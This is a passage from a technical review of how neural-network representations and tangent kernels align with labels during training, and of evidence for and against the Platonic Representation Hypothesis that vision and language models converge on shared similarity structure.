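In another test, Baratin and colleagues added 1,000 difficult examples, either digits with random labels or Japanese characters, to 10,000 ordinary handwritten digits. The kernel aligned faster and more strongly with the labels of the ordinary digits than with those of the difficult examples. Its alignment on the Japanese characters, which have a pattern to learn, unlike the randomly labelled digits, increased later in training. Because larger eigenvalues mean faster learning, this shift speeds up learning of easy patterns at first and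 harder ones later.

Depth and learning rate affected the size of these effects. Deeper networks aligned more, which agrees with the linear theory. After its initial drop, the effective rank was about three times as high with a learning rate of 0.003 as with 0.01. A kernel's movement therefore depends on both the task and how the network is trained.

### Alignment by layer

The tangent kernel is a sum over layers, so we can also compare each layer's term with the labels. Baratin and colleagues found that alignment was highest in some of the intermediate layers, where it exceeded 0.5. They had expected it to rise steadily towards the output, and had no intuitive explanation for the low values there. Lou and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected networks with 10 and 20 layers. Most of the increase in alignment happened during the first few passes through the data.

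Lou and colleagues propose that alignment peaks at the intermediate depth where activation similarities and gradient similarities have lost comparable amounts of information about the inputs. In a network with L layers, this depth grows as L^(3/5), so making the network ten times as deep should move the peak about four times as far from the input. They report an excellent match with their experiments.

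The fall in alignment near the output also has a simpler cause, at least for the output layer itself. For a ten-class problem, both studies use a label matrix with nonzero entries in the blocks for every pair of outputs. The output layer's term is zero in the blocks that pair different outputs, so it can match only a small part of the label matrix. Even if the last hidden layer grouped the images perfectly by class, the term's alignment would be only about 0.1.

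Canatar and Pehlevan avoid this problem by comparing each layer's Gram matrix with a label matrix that has one entry per pair of images. They trained 48 ResNets on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, optimisers and other settings, and kept the 36 that reached at least 95% training accuracy. For these networks, average alignment with the labels increased from layer to layer and was highest in the last hidden layer, while similarity to the raw images decreased.

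The networks' accuracy on test images ranged from 58.2% to 94.7%, so Canatar and Pehlevan could also check whether alignment went along with better generalisation:

| CKA with the labels | Correlation with test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last hidden layer, training images | 0.53 |
| Last hidden layer, test images | 0.85 |
| Average over layers, training images | 0.83 |
| Average over layers, test images | 0.92 |

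One network had nearly perfect alignment in its last two layers on the training images but was only 75.2% accurate on test images. The choice of optimiser may explain part of the weak correlation in the first row, because using momentum correlated at 0.94 with alignment on the training images but at only 0.45 with test accuracy. The higher correlations could partly reflect the difference between networks trained with and without altered copies of the images, since training on these copies correlated with test accuracy at 0.81 by itself.

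They then compared the two kinds of kernel in a smaller network with four hidden layers of 200 units, trained on 10,000 handwritten digits. The tangent kernel, summed over the classes, approached the label matrix during training, and the last hidden layer's Gram matrix appeared to dominate this sum. So in this network, as in the linear one, the tangent kernel's alignment mostly reflected a change in the representation that one could have measured directly.

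Measuring the representation directly is also easier. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* reports that CKA on hidden activations was more reliable than CKA between tangent kernels, which was noisy. Once the researchers multiplied training time by the learning rate and divided it by γ, the last hidden layer's alignment with the labels followed nearly the same course in networks with different γ.

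### The kernel after training

Defenders of the kernel view can accept that the starting kernel describes the learned function poorly and argue that the kernel after training still describes it. If they are right, kernel regression theory applies to trained networks as long as one uses the final kernel.

Alexander Atanasov and colleagues argued in 2021 that in networks that start with small weights, the kernel can align with the task while the output is still close to zero, and grow in size only afterwards. They called this silent alignment. Nearly all of the change in the output then happens after the kernel has reached its final shape, so the result is the same as kernel regression with the final kernel. According to *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, the original argument concerned linear networks trained on whitened data, which have equal variance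 in every direction.

The same study found silent alignment during the loss plateau at large γ in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. In a convolutional network, alignment increased only slightly, and the increase reversed after the loss had dropped. These results support the proposed order of events but are only indirect evidence that regression with the final kernel would give the network's predictions.

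The argument may not apply to every optimiser. In the study's simplified model, the plateau exists because small weights keep one another's gradients small. With Adam, a common optimiser for large models, the size of each step depends little on the size of the gradient, so the network leaves the plateau almost at once. The researchers conclude that silent alignment does not occur with Adam.

Part of the defenders' claim holds for any network of a certain kind, whatever happened during training. If a network with L layers has no biases and uses ReLU or linear units, multiplying all its weights by a positive number s multiplies its output by s^L. Differentiating with respect to s and setting s to 1 gives

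f(x) = (1/L) θ · ∇f(x)

where θ is the list of weights. The trained function is therefore always a linear readout of the network's own tangent features. For network F, L is 2 and θ · ∇f(x) equals 2(x₁ + x₂). This identity holds for untrained networks as well, so it is no evidence that a network learned by kernel regression. The real test is to fit a readout of the final tangent features to the training labels alone and see whether it agrees with the network on new inputs.

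Even if the test succeeds, the final kernel only describes the trained network, because one has to train the network to obtain the kernel. Unlike the starting kernel, the final kernel also depends on the labels. If it has come close to yyᵀ, regression will fit the training labels very easily, but the theory doesn't explain how the network arrived at that kernel.

### What alignment with the labels misses

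Networks can learn features in different ways even if their kernels align equally well with the labels. To study these differences, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, treat the representations of each class's inputs as a cloud of points and measure how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds.

Their measure, manifold capacity, is roughly the number of classes divided by the number of dimensions needed to separate them. They find the number of dimensions by splitting the classes into two groups at random, projecting the clouds onto random subspaces of different sizes, and checking whether the groups remain separable. Capacity is high when few dimensions are enough.

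They compared capacity with older measures in two-layer networks that classified random Gaussian clouds. They set an output scale like Chizat's and used it as the ground truth for feature learning. Capacity distinguished the scales better than the change in the weights or the CKA of either the tangent kernel or the representation with the labels. In a second experiment, they varied how well the clouds were separated before training. The CKA between the representation and the labels ranked these starting points in the wrong order.

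This is evidence against using label alignment to measure how much a network has learned about its task. It is weaker evidence against the tangent kernel itself, because Chou and colleagues did not measure the distance between the starting and final kernels, and they accept that label alignment can detect when features change. The comparison also used small networks and synthetic data.

Capacity is useful partly because one can break it down further. It depends approximately on two properties of the clouds,

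capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D

where R is a cloud's radius relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and D is its effective dimension. Clouds with a radius of 1 and a dimension of 10 have a capacity of about 0.2, and so do clouds with a radius of 0.5 and a dimension of 25. Networks can therefore reach the same capacity with quite different geometries.

Chou and colleagues studied recurrent networks trained on tasks from neuroscience. Networks whose initial weight matrices had low rank started with lower capacity than those with high rank, but both ended with about the same capacity. The low-rank networks finished with larger clouds of lower dimension. Judged by the change in their weights, they had learned more richly, but part of that difference came from their worse starting point.

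The geometry can also keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. In a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, training and test accuracy levelled off quickly, but the clouds went through at least four stages. They shrank, became more aligned with one another, moved apart and finally stabilised.

More feature learning did not always produce more useful features, either. Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different output scales, then fitted a linear readout to each network's last hidden layer to recognise CIFAR-100 classes. The readout's accuracy improved as training became richer, then fell drastically in the richest networks, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 showed no such drop. In the VGG-11 networks, the clouds for the new classes had grown relative to their centres' distance from the origin. The richest networks had adapted to their own ten classes and lost distinctions that other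 tasks need.

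## Do capable networks converge on the same similarities?

Large vision and language models learn from much broader collections of images or text than CIFAR-10, and people use their representations for many tasks. If one way of arranging the inputs suits most of these tasks, separately trained models might all learn it.

Earlier studies had found signs of such convergence. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) survey them in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*. Among the work they cite, Morcos and colleagues found that networks that generalise well are more alike than networks that overfit, and Roeder and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of models, the function a model computes determines its representation up to a linear map.

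### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalized such observations in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and even modalities (such as images and text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all the prisoners see of real objects.

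Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its kernel, so their claim is about similarity matrices. They predict that models' kernels for the same data will grow more alike as the models improve. They also claim that the kernel the models approach reflects which events in the world tend to occur together. Evidence that models are becoming alike does not by itself support this second claim, because they could become alike for other reasons.

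Their first test used 78 vision models that differed in design, objective and training data. They grouped the models by how well their representations transferred to a set of new visual tasks, then measured how much the models in each group agreed on which photographs of places were nearest neighbours. The strongest models resembled one another much more than the weak ones did. However, strong models may also share more of their training methods and data.

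The second test compared vision models with language models. These cannot process the same input, so Huh and colleagues gave the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the images' captions. They computed a similarity matrix for each model and measured how well the matrices matched using mutual k-nearest neighbours. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that matched the vision models more closely also did better at common-sense reasoning and mathematics problems.

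CLIP models, which are vision models trained on images with captions, scored highest. Their scores fell after further training on image classification alone, so exposure to language evidently accounts for part of the match.

The highest score was only 0.16, with k = 10, so an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. By chance they would share about 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum score of 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

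### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for only a few tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep a large model from learning its own needlessly complicated one.

The first two reasons mainly restrict the input-output function a network computes. Braun and colleagues showed that, at least in linear networks, the similarities between hidden representations can still vary widely when this function is fixed, so much of the convergence probably has to come from the tendency towards simple solutions.

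Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each modality records every event in its own way. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell whether they occurred close together in time or came from unrelated moments. If it uses the dot product of the two representations as its log odds, the best possible representation f satisfies

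f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b form a nearby pair, P(a) and P(b) are their separate frequencies, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance and negative if less often.

For example, suppose that sun and rain are equally common. In 40% of nearby pairs both moments are sunny, in 40% both are rainy, in 10% sun comes before rain, and in 10% rain comes before sun. The PMI of sun with itself is log(0.4/0.25), or 0.47, and that of sun with rain is log(0.1/0.25), or −0.92. No vectors have these dot products, but adding 0.22 to both, which does not affect CKA, gives 0.69 and −0.69. A model can produce these dot products by placing sun at 0.83 on a line and rain at −0.83.

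A model that sees photographs of the weather and a model that reads the words "sun" and "rain" encounter the same probabilities, so they learn the same kernel. This holds only if each observation corresponds to exactly one event. If the word "weather" were used for both sun and rain, the PMI would be log 1 = 0 and the language model could not distinguish them.

Huh and colleagues concede that real images and sentences do not meet this condition. A caption omits most of what is in a photograph, and sentences can express ideas that a photograph cannot, such as a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that the amount of information two modalities share limits how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions improved the match between language and vision models.

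The proof also assumes enough data and successful training, and it covers only some contrastive learners. Most language models learn by predicting text instead, and Huh and colleagues rely on separate results to argue that such models capture similar statistics. In a small experiment, they found that language models and co-occurrences in images both gave an arrangement of colours close to that of human perception.

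If the idealised argument held for real models, their dot products would be equal, so their distances would be too, and linear CKA would approach 1. The nearest-neighbour scores test only part of this prediction.

### The calibrated re-test

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison, calibrating it against a null baseline of shuffled pairings to correct for layer width and for the search over layers.

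The researchers used 1,024 image–caption pairs from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of models. The 12 language models came from three families and the vision models from five. Layer widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of inputs to eight times that number. For each pair of models, the researchers reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, as Huh and colleagues had done, and calibrated the whole search. They then correlated the scores with the language models' ability:

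| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Much of the apparent trend in CKA and Procrustes thus came from the stronger models being wider and deeper. The remaining correlations are weak evidence of a trend. If each language model counts as one observation, a correlation among the 12 models has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level.

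Calibration may also have hidden part of a real trend, since it can understate the similarity of layers that differ in dimension. If the larger language models use many more dimensions than the vision models, calibration would understate their similarity more than it does for smaller language models. Computing debiased CKA on the same 204 pairs would test this.

From these results, the researchers propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart inputs are. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis without refuting it, because models with the same distances would also have the same neighbours. They also caution that similarity has no true scale to check against, so they report whether there is evidence of convergence and don't claim to prove it.

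Their evidence about distances comes from RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which showed no alignment after calibration. With only 1,024 inputs, this is a weak test. If few of the inputs lie close together, the similarity matrices are nearly diagonal and shuffling hardly changes them, so calibration removes the score whether or not the distances agree.

CKA and neighbour scores also gave different results when the researchers compared language models with video models. CKA showed no trend, while neighbour scores rose with language ability for the two largest video models but not for the smaller ones.

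### How near is a near neighbour?

An input's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of a collection of 1,024 inputs. If the collection is varied, some of them may have little in common with that input. Two models can then have the same neighbours for it because the collection contains nothing more similar.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a larger collection, searching for neighbours of the original 1,024 inputs among up to 15 million image–caption pairs. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. In a large collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption naming the same make.

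The scores remain far above chance, which is less than one in a million for k = 10 in the largest collection. Smaller neighbourhoods are harder to match, so some decline was likely. But pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. When k was kept at 1% of the collection as it grew, the score for images and text stayed about the same.

The trend with language ability depended on k in the same way. With a million pairs, it disappeared at k = 10 and returned when k was 1% of the collection. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the agreement is real but coarse, and that the agreement labelled local in the calibrated re-test is the same broad grouping that global measures detect.

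Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer models continue the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 pairs. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend continued in part on two measures closer to plain text prediction. All these comparisons used the same vision model, which Koepke and colleagues acknowledge may itself limit the alignment score.

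A further experiment, on ImageNet photographs with generated captions, shows how much the measure matters. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured with CKA, but 51–58% when measured with RSA using a rank correlation. The three largest components carried 80% of the weight in CKA. RSA was 0.75 on these components alone and fell to 0.55 as the researchers added the smaller ones. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap.

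Koepke and colleagues attribute the gap to fine detail within categories, but their figures only partly support this. Within single classes, RSA between images and text reached 77–85% of the level between vision models. For class averages, image–text RSA was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 between the two least similar vision models. By this measure, the gap was about as large between classes as within them.

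### Which inputs belong together, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the Aristotelian interpretation for another reason. Mutual k-nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference, in scale or in the kind of relation compared, could explain why one trend survived calibration and the other did not.

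To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. One way to build it is to go through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and add a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected. With n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of these links that two representations have in common. You et al. call it H₀ skeleton overlap, after the branch of topology that describes how separate groups merge.

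For example, two networks might place four inputs, P, Q, R and S, at these positions on a line:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Second network | 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

In both networks, P and Q are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are R and S, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1. In the first network, the tree links P to Q and R to S, then joins the two groups with a link of length 4 from Q to R. In the second, P is closer than Q to the other group, so the last link goes from P to R, with length 3. The trees share two of their three links, so the overlap is 2/3. For two unrelated trees, the expected overlap is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 inputs.

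You and colleagues then add distances without changing the relations. Each shared neighbour or link counts with the weight

w = exp(−|log d − log d′| / τ)

where d and d′ are its lengths in the two networks, each divided by the 90th percentile of that network's distances. A small τ requires close agreement, while a very large τ gives every weight as 1 and restores the original score.

In the example, the 90th percentile is the same in both networks and cancels out. The link from R to S has length 1 in both, so its weight is 1. The link from P to Q has length 1 in one network and 2 in the other. With τ = 1, its weight is ½, so the neighbour score falls from 1 to 0.75 and the tree score from 0.67 to 0.50. With τ = 0.1, its weight is about 0.001, and the scores fall to 0.50 and 0.33.

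They applied these measures to the same kind of data as the calibrated re-test, again with 204 pairs of models, 1,024 image–caption pairs and calibration over the whole layer search. Both the neighbour score and the tree overlap were significant for every pair, and both generally rose with the size of the models. Across the pairs, the two had a rank correlation of 0.968. Requiring distances to agree lowered them at nearly the same rate:

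| Tolerance τ | Neighbour score retained | Tree overlap retained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A smaller τ lowers the score whenever distances differ at all, so the fall alone is not surprising. More importantly, the rise with model size also flattened as τ decreased, for both neighbours and trees. Scale made a clear difference only under the strictest requirement. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still had significant neighbour scores, compared with 40.2% for trees. The results were similar with a different distance measure and with 143 pairs of video and language models.

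These results support the view that models agree on relations more than on distances. The measured disagreement in distances depends on the tolerance, τ. If we ignore calibration, retaining 85.6% at τ = 1 corresponds to a typical mismatch of about 17%. At τ = 0.01, a 1% mismatch reduces a link's weight to 0.37, and even two models of the same modality might not agree that closely. Running the same test on pairs of language models would show how much of the disagreement is specific to comparing images with text.

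The evidence for global agreement is weaker, because at least half of the tree's links join an input to its nearest neighbour. The tree always includes such a link for each input, since the input is still unconnected when that pair comes up, and one link can fill this role for at most two inputs. This could explain part of the high correlation with the neighbour score. You and colleagues note that individual links are often short and that the tree captures only one form of global structure. Scoring only the links that join separate neighbourhoods would be a stricter test.

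### Signal, noise and sample size

*Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (Umar and Laio, 2026) offers a simpler reason why networks might become more alike. Every network learns from both the pattern and the noise in its data. Networks trained on separate samples share the pattern but not the noise, so cleaner or more plentiful data should make them more similar.

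They derive the effect exactly for two-layer linear networks. The target is a fixed linear function of d inputs plus random noise. Two networks start from small weights and train on separate samples of n examples each. As in the earlier explanation of kernel alignment, each network's hidden layer responds to only one direction in the input, so comparing the two hidden layers means comparing two directions.

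Let s be the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise, and let α = n/d. With more examples than dimensions, each network learns the true weights plus an error whose variance is proportional to 1/(α − 1). The errors of the two networks are independent, so only the true weights contribute to the correlation ρ between the directions:

ρ = s / (s + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1

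With fewer examples than dimensions, each network sees only part of the input space, and the formula becomes

ρ = αs / (s + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1

These formulas give the following correlations:

| Examples per dimension α | s = 1 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

For these one-dimensional representations, the true linear CKA is ρ². Umar and Laio instead measure how well the nearest neighbours in one representation predict closeness in the other. This measure also increases with ρ.

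The correlation always rises with more signal but can fall with more data. It falls to zero when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions, the interpolation threshold of a linear model. At this point the network can only just fit every example, and small amounts of noise cause large changes in the weights. The derivation assumes that the two samples vary along the same directions, but simulations with independent samples closely matched its result.

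ReLU networks and convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers trained the two networks in each pair on non-overlapping sets of images and replaced some labels with random ones. Fewer random labels made the networks more alike. Similarity again dipped near the interpolation threshold, though it did not reach zero in the ReLU networks.

Umar and Laio also conclude that alignment and performance do not always change together. In the linear case with α above 1, a stronger signal makes the networks more alike but leaves their absolute error on new inputs unchanged. However, the error falls as a share of the variation in the target, so this example is only weak evidence against the link between capability and alignment.

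Umar and Laio's account could explain why models trained on more data agree more, without assuming that size itself causes convergence. The similarity they describe comes from what the networks learn, unlike the similarity of infinitely wide networks. But they tested only networks of one modality, all trained on the same source of data. Extending the account to images and text requires assuming that both contain a common signal, which is close to what Huh and colleagues set out to show.

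### What shared data could explain

The common signal might come from the world or from the way people record it. Photographers and writers choose similar subjects, and websites put pictures next to related text. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement at the level of broad categories. Many language models were probably also trained on the Wikipedia captions used to test them. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are another shared influence, since they prefer similar designs and often aim for human-like behaviour.

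The PMI argument concerns co-occurrences in the training data, so it does not distinguish between these sources. If people mostly photograph and describe beaches in the sun, both models will learn to associate beaches with sun, however often it rains there. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the test inputs as well as the trained model, so model capacity alone is unlikely to explain alignment.

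A simulated world could separate these explanations, because the experimenter would know which events occur together. One would train a vision model on rendered scenes and compare it with language models trained on three sets of descriptions:

| Descriptions used for training | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| The same scenes that the vision model saw | This gives the reference level. |
| New scenes from the same world | Lower agreement, even with plentiful data, would point to overlap in the training material. |
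| Scenes with the same objects in different combinations | Lower agreement here alone would point to shared co-occurrences, as in the PMI argument. |

If agreement stayed equally high in all three cases, the models would be capturing something about the objects that does not depend on how often the objects appear together. Varying model size, the number of examples and the amount of noise separately would test Umar and Laio's account. At a fixed model size, they would expect less noise to raise agreement and more examples to lower it near the interpolation threshold.

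The result could still depend on the choice of measure. The test collection should be dense enough for each input to have truly similar neighbours, and the comparison should include distances as well as neighbours. Comparing two vision models with each other, and two language models with each other, would show how much agreement to expect within one modality if the models in each pair were trained on separate samples.
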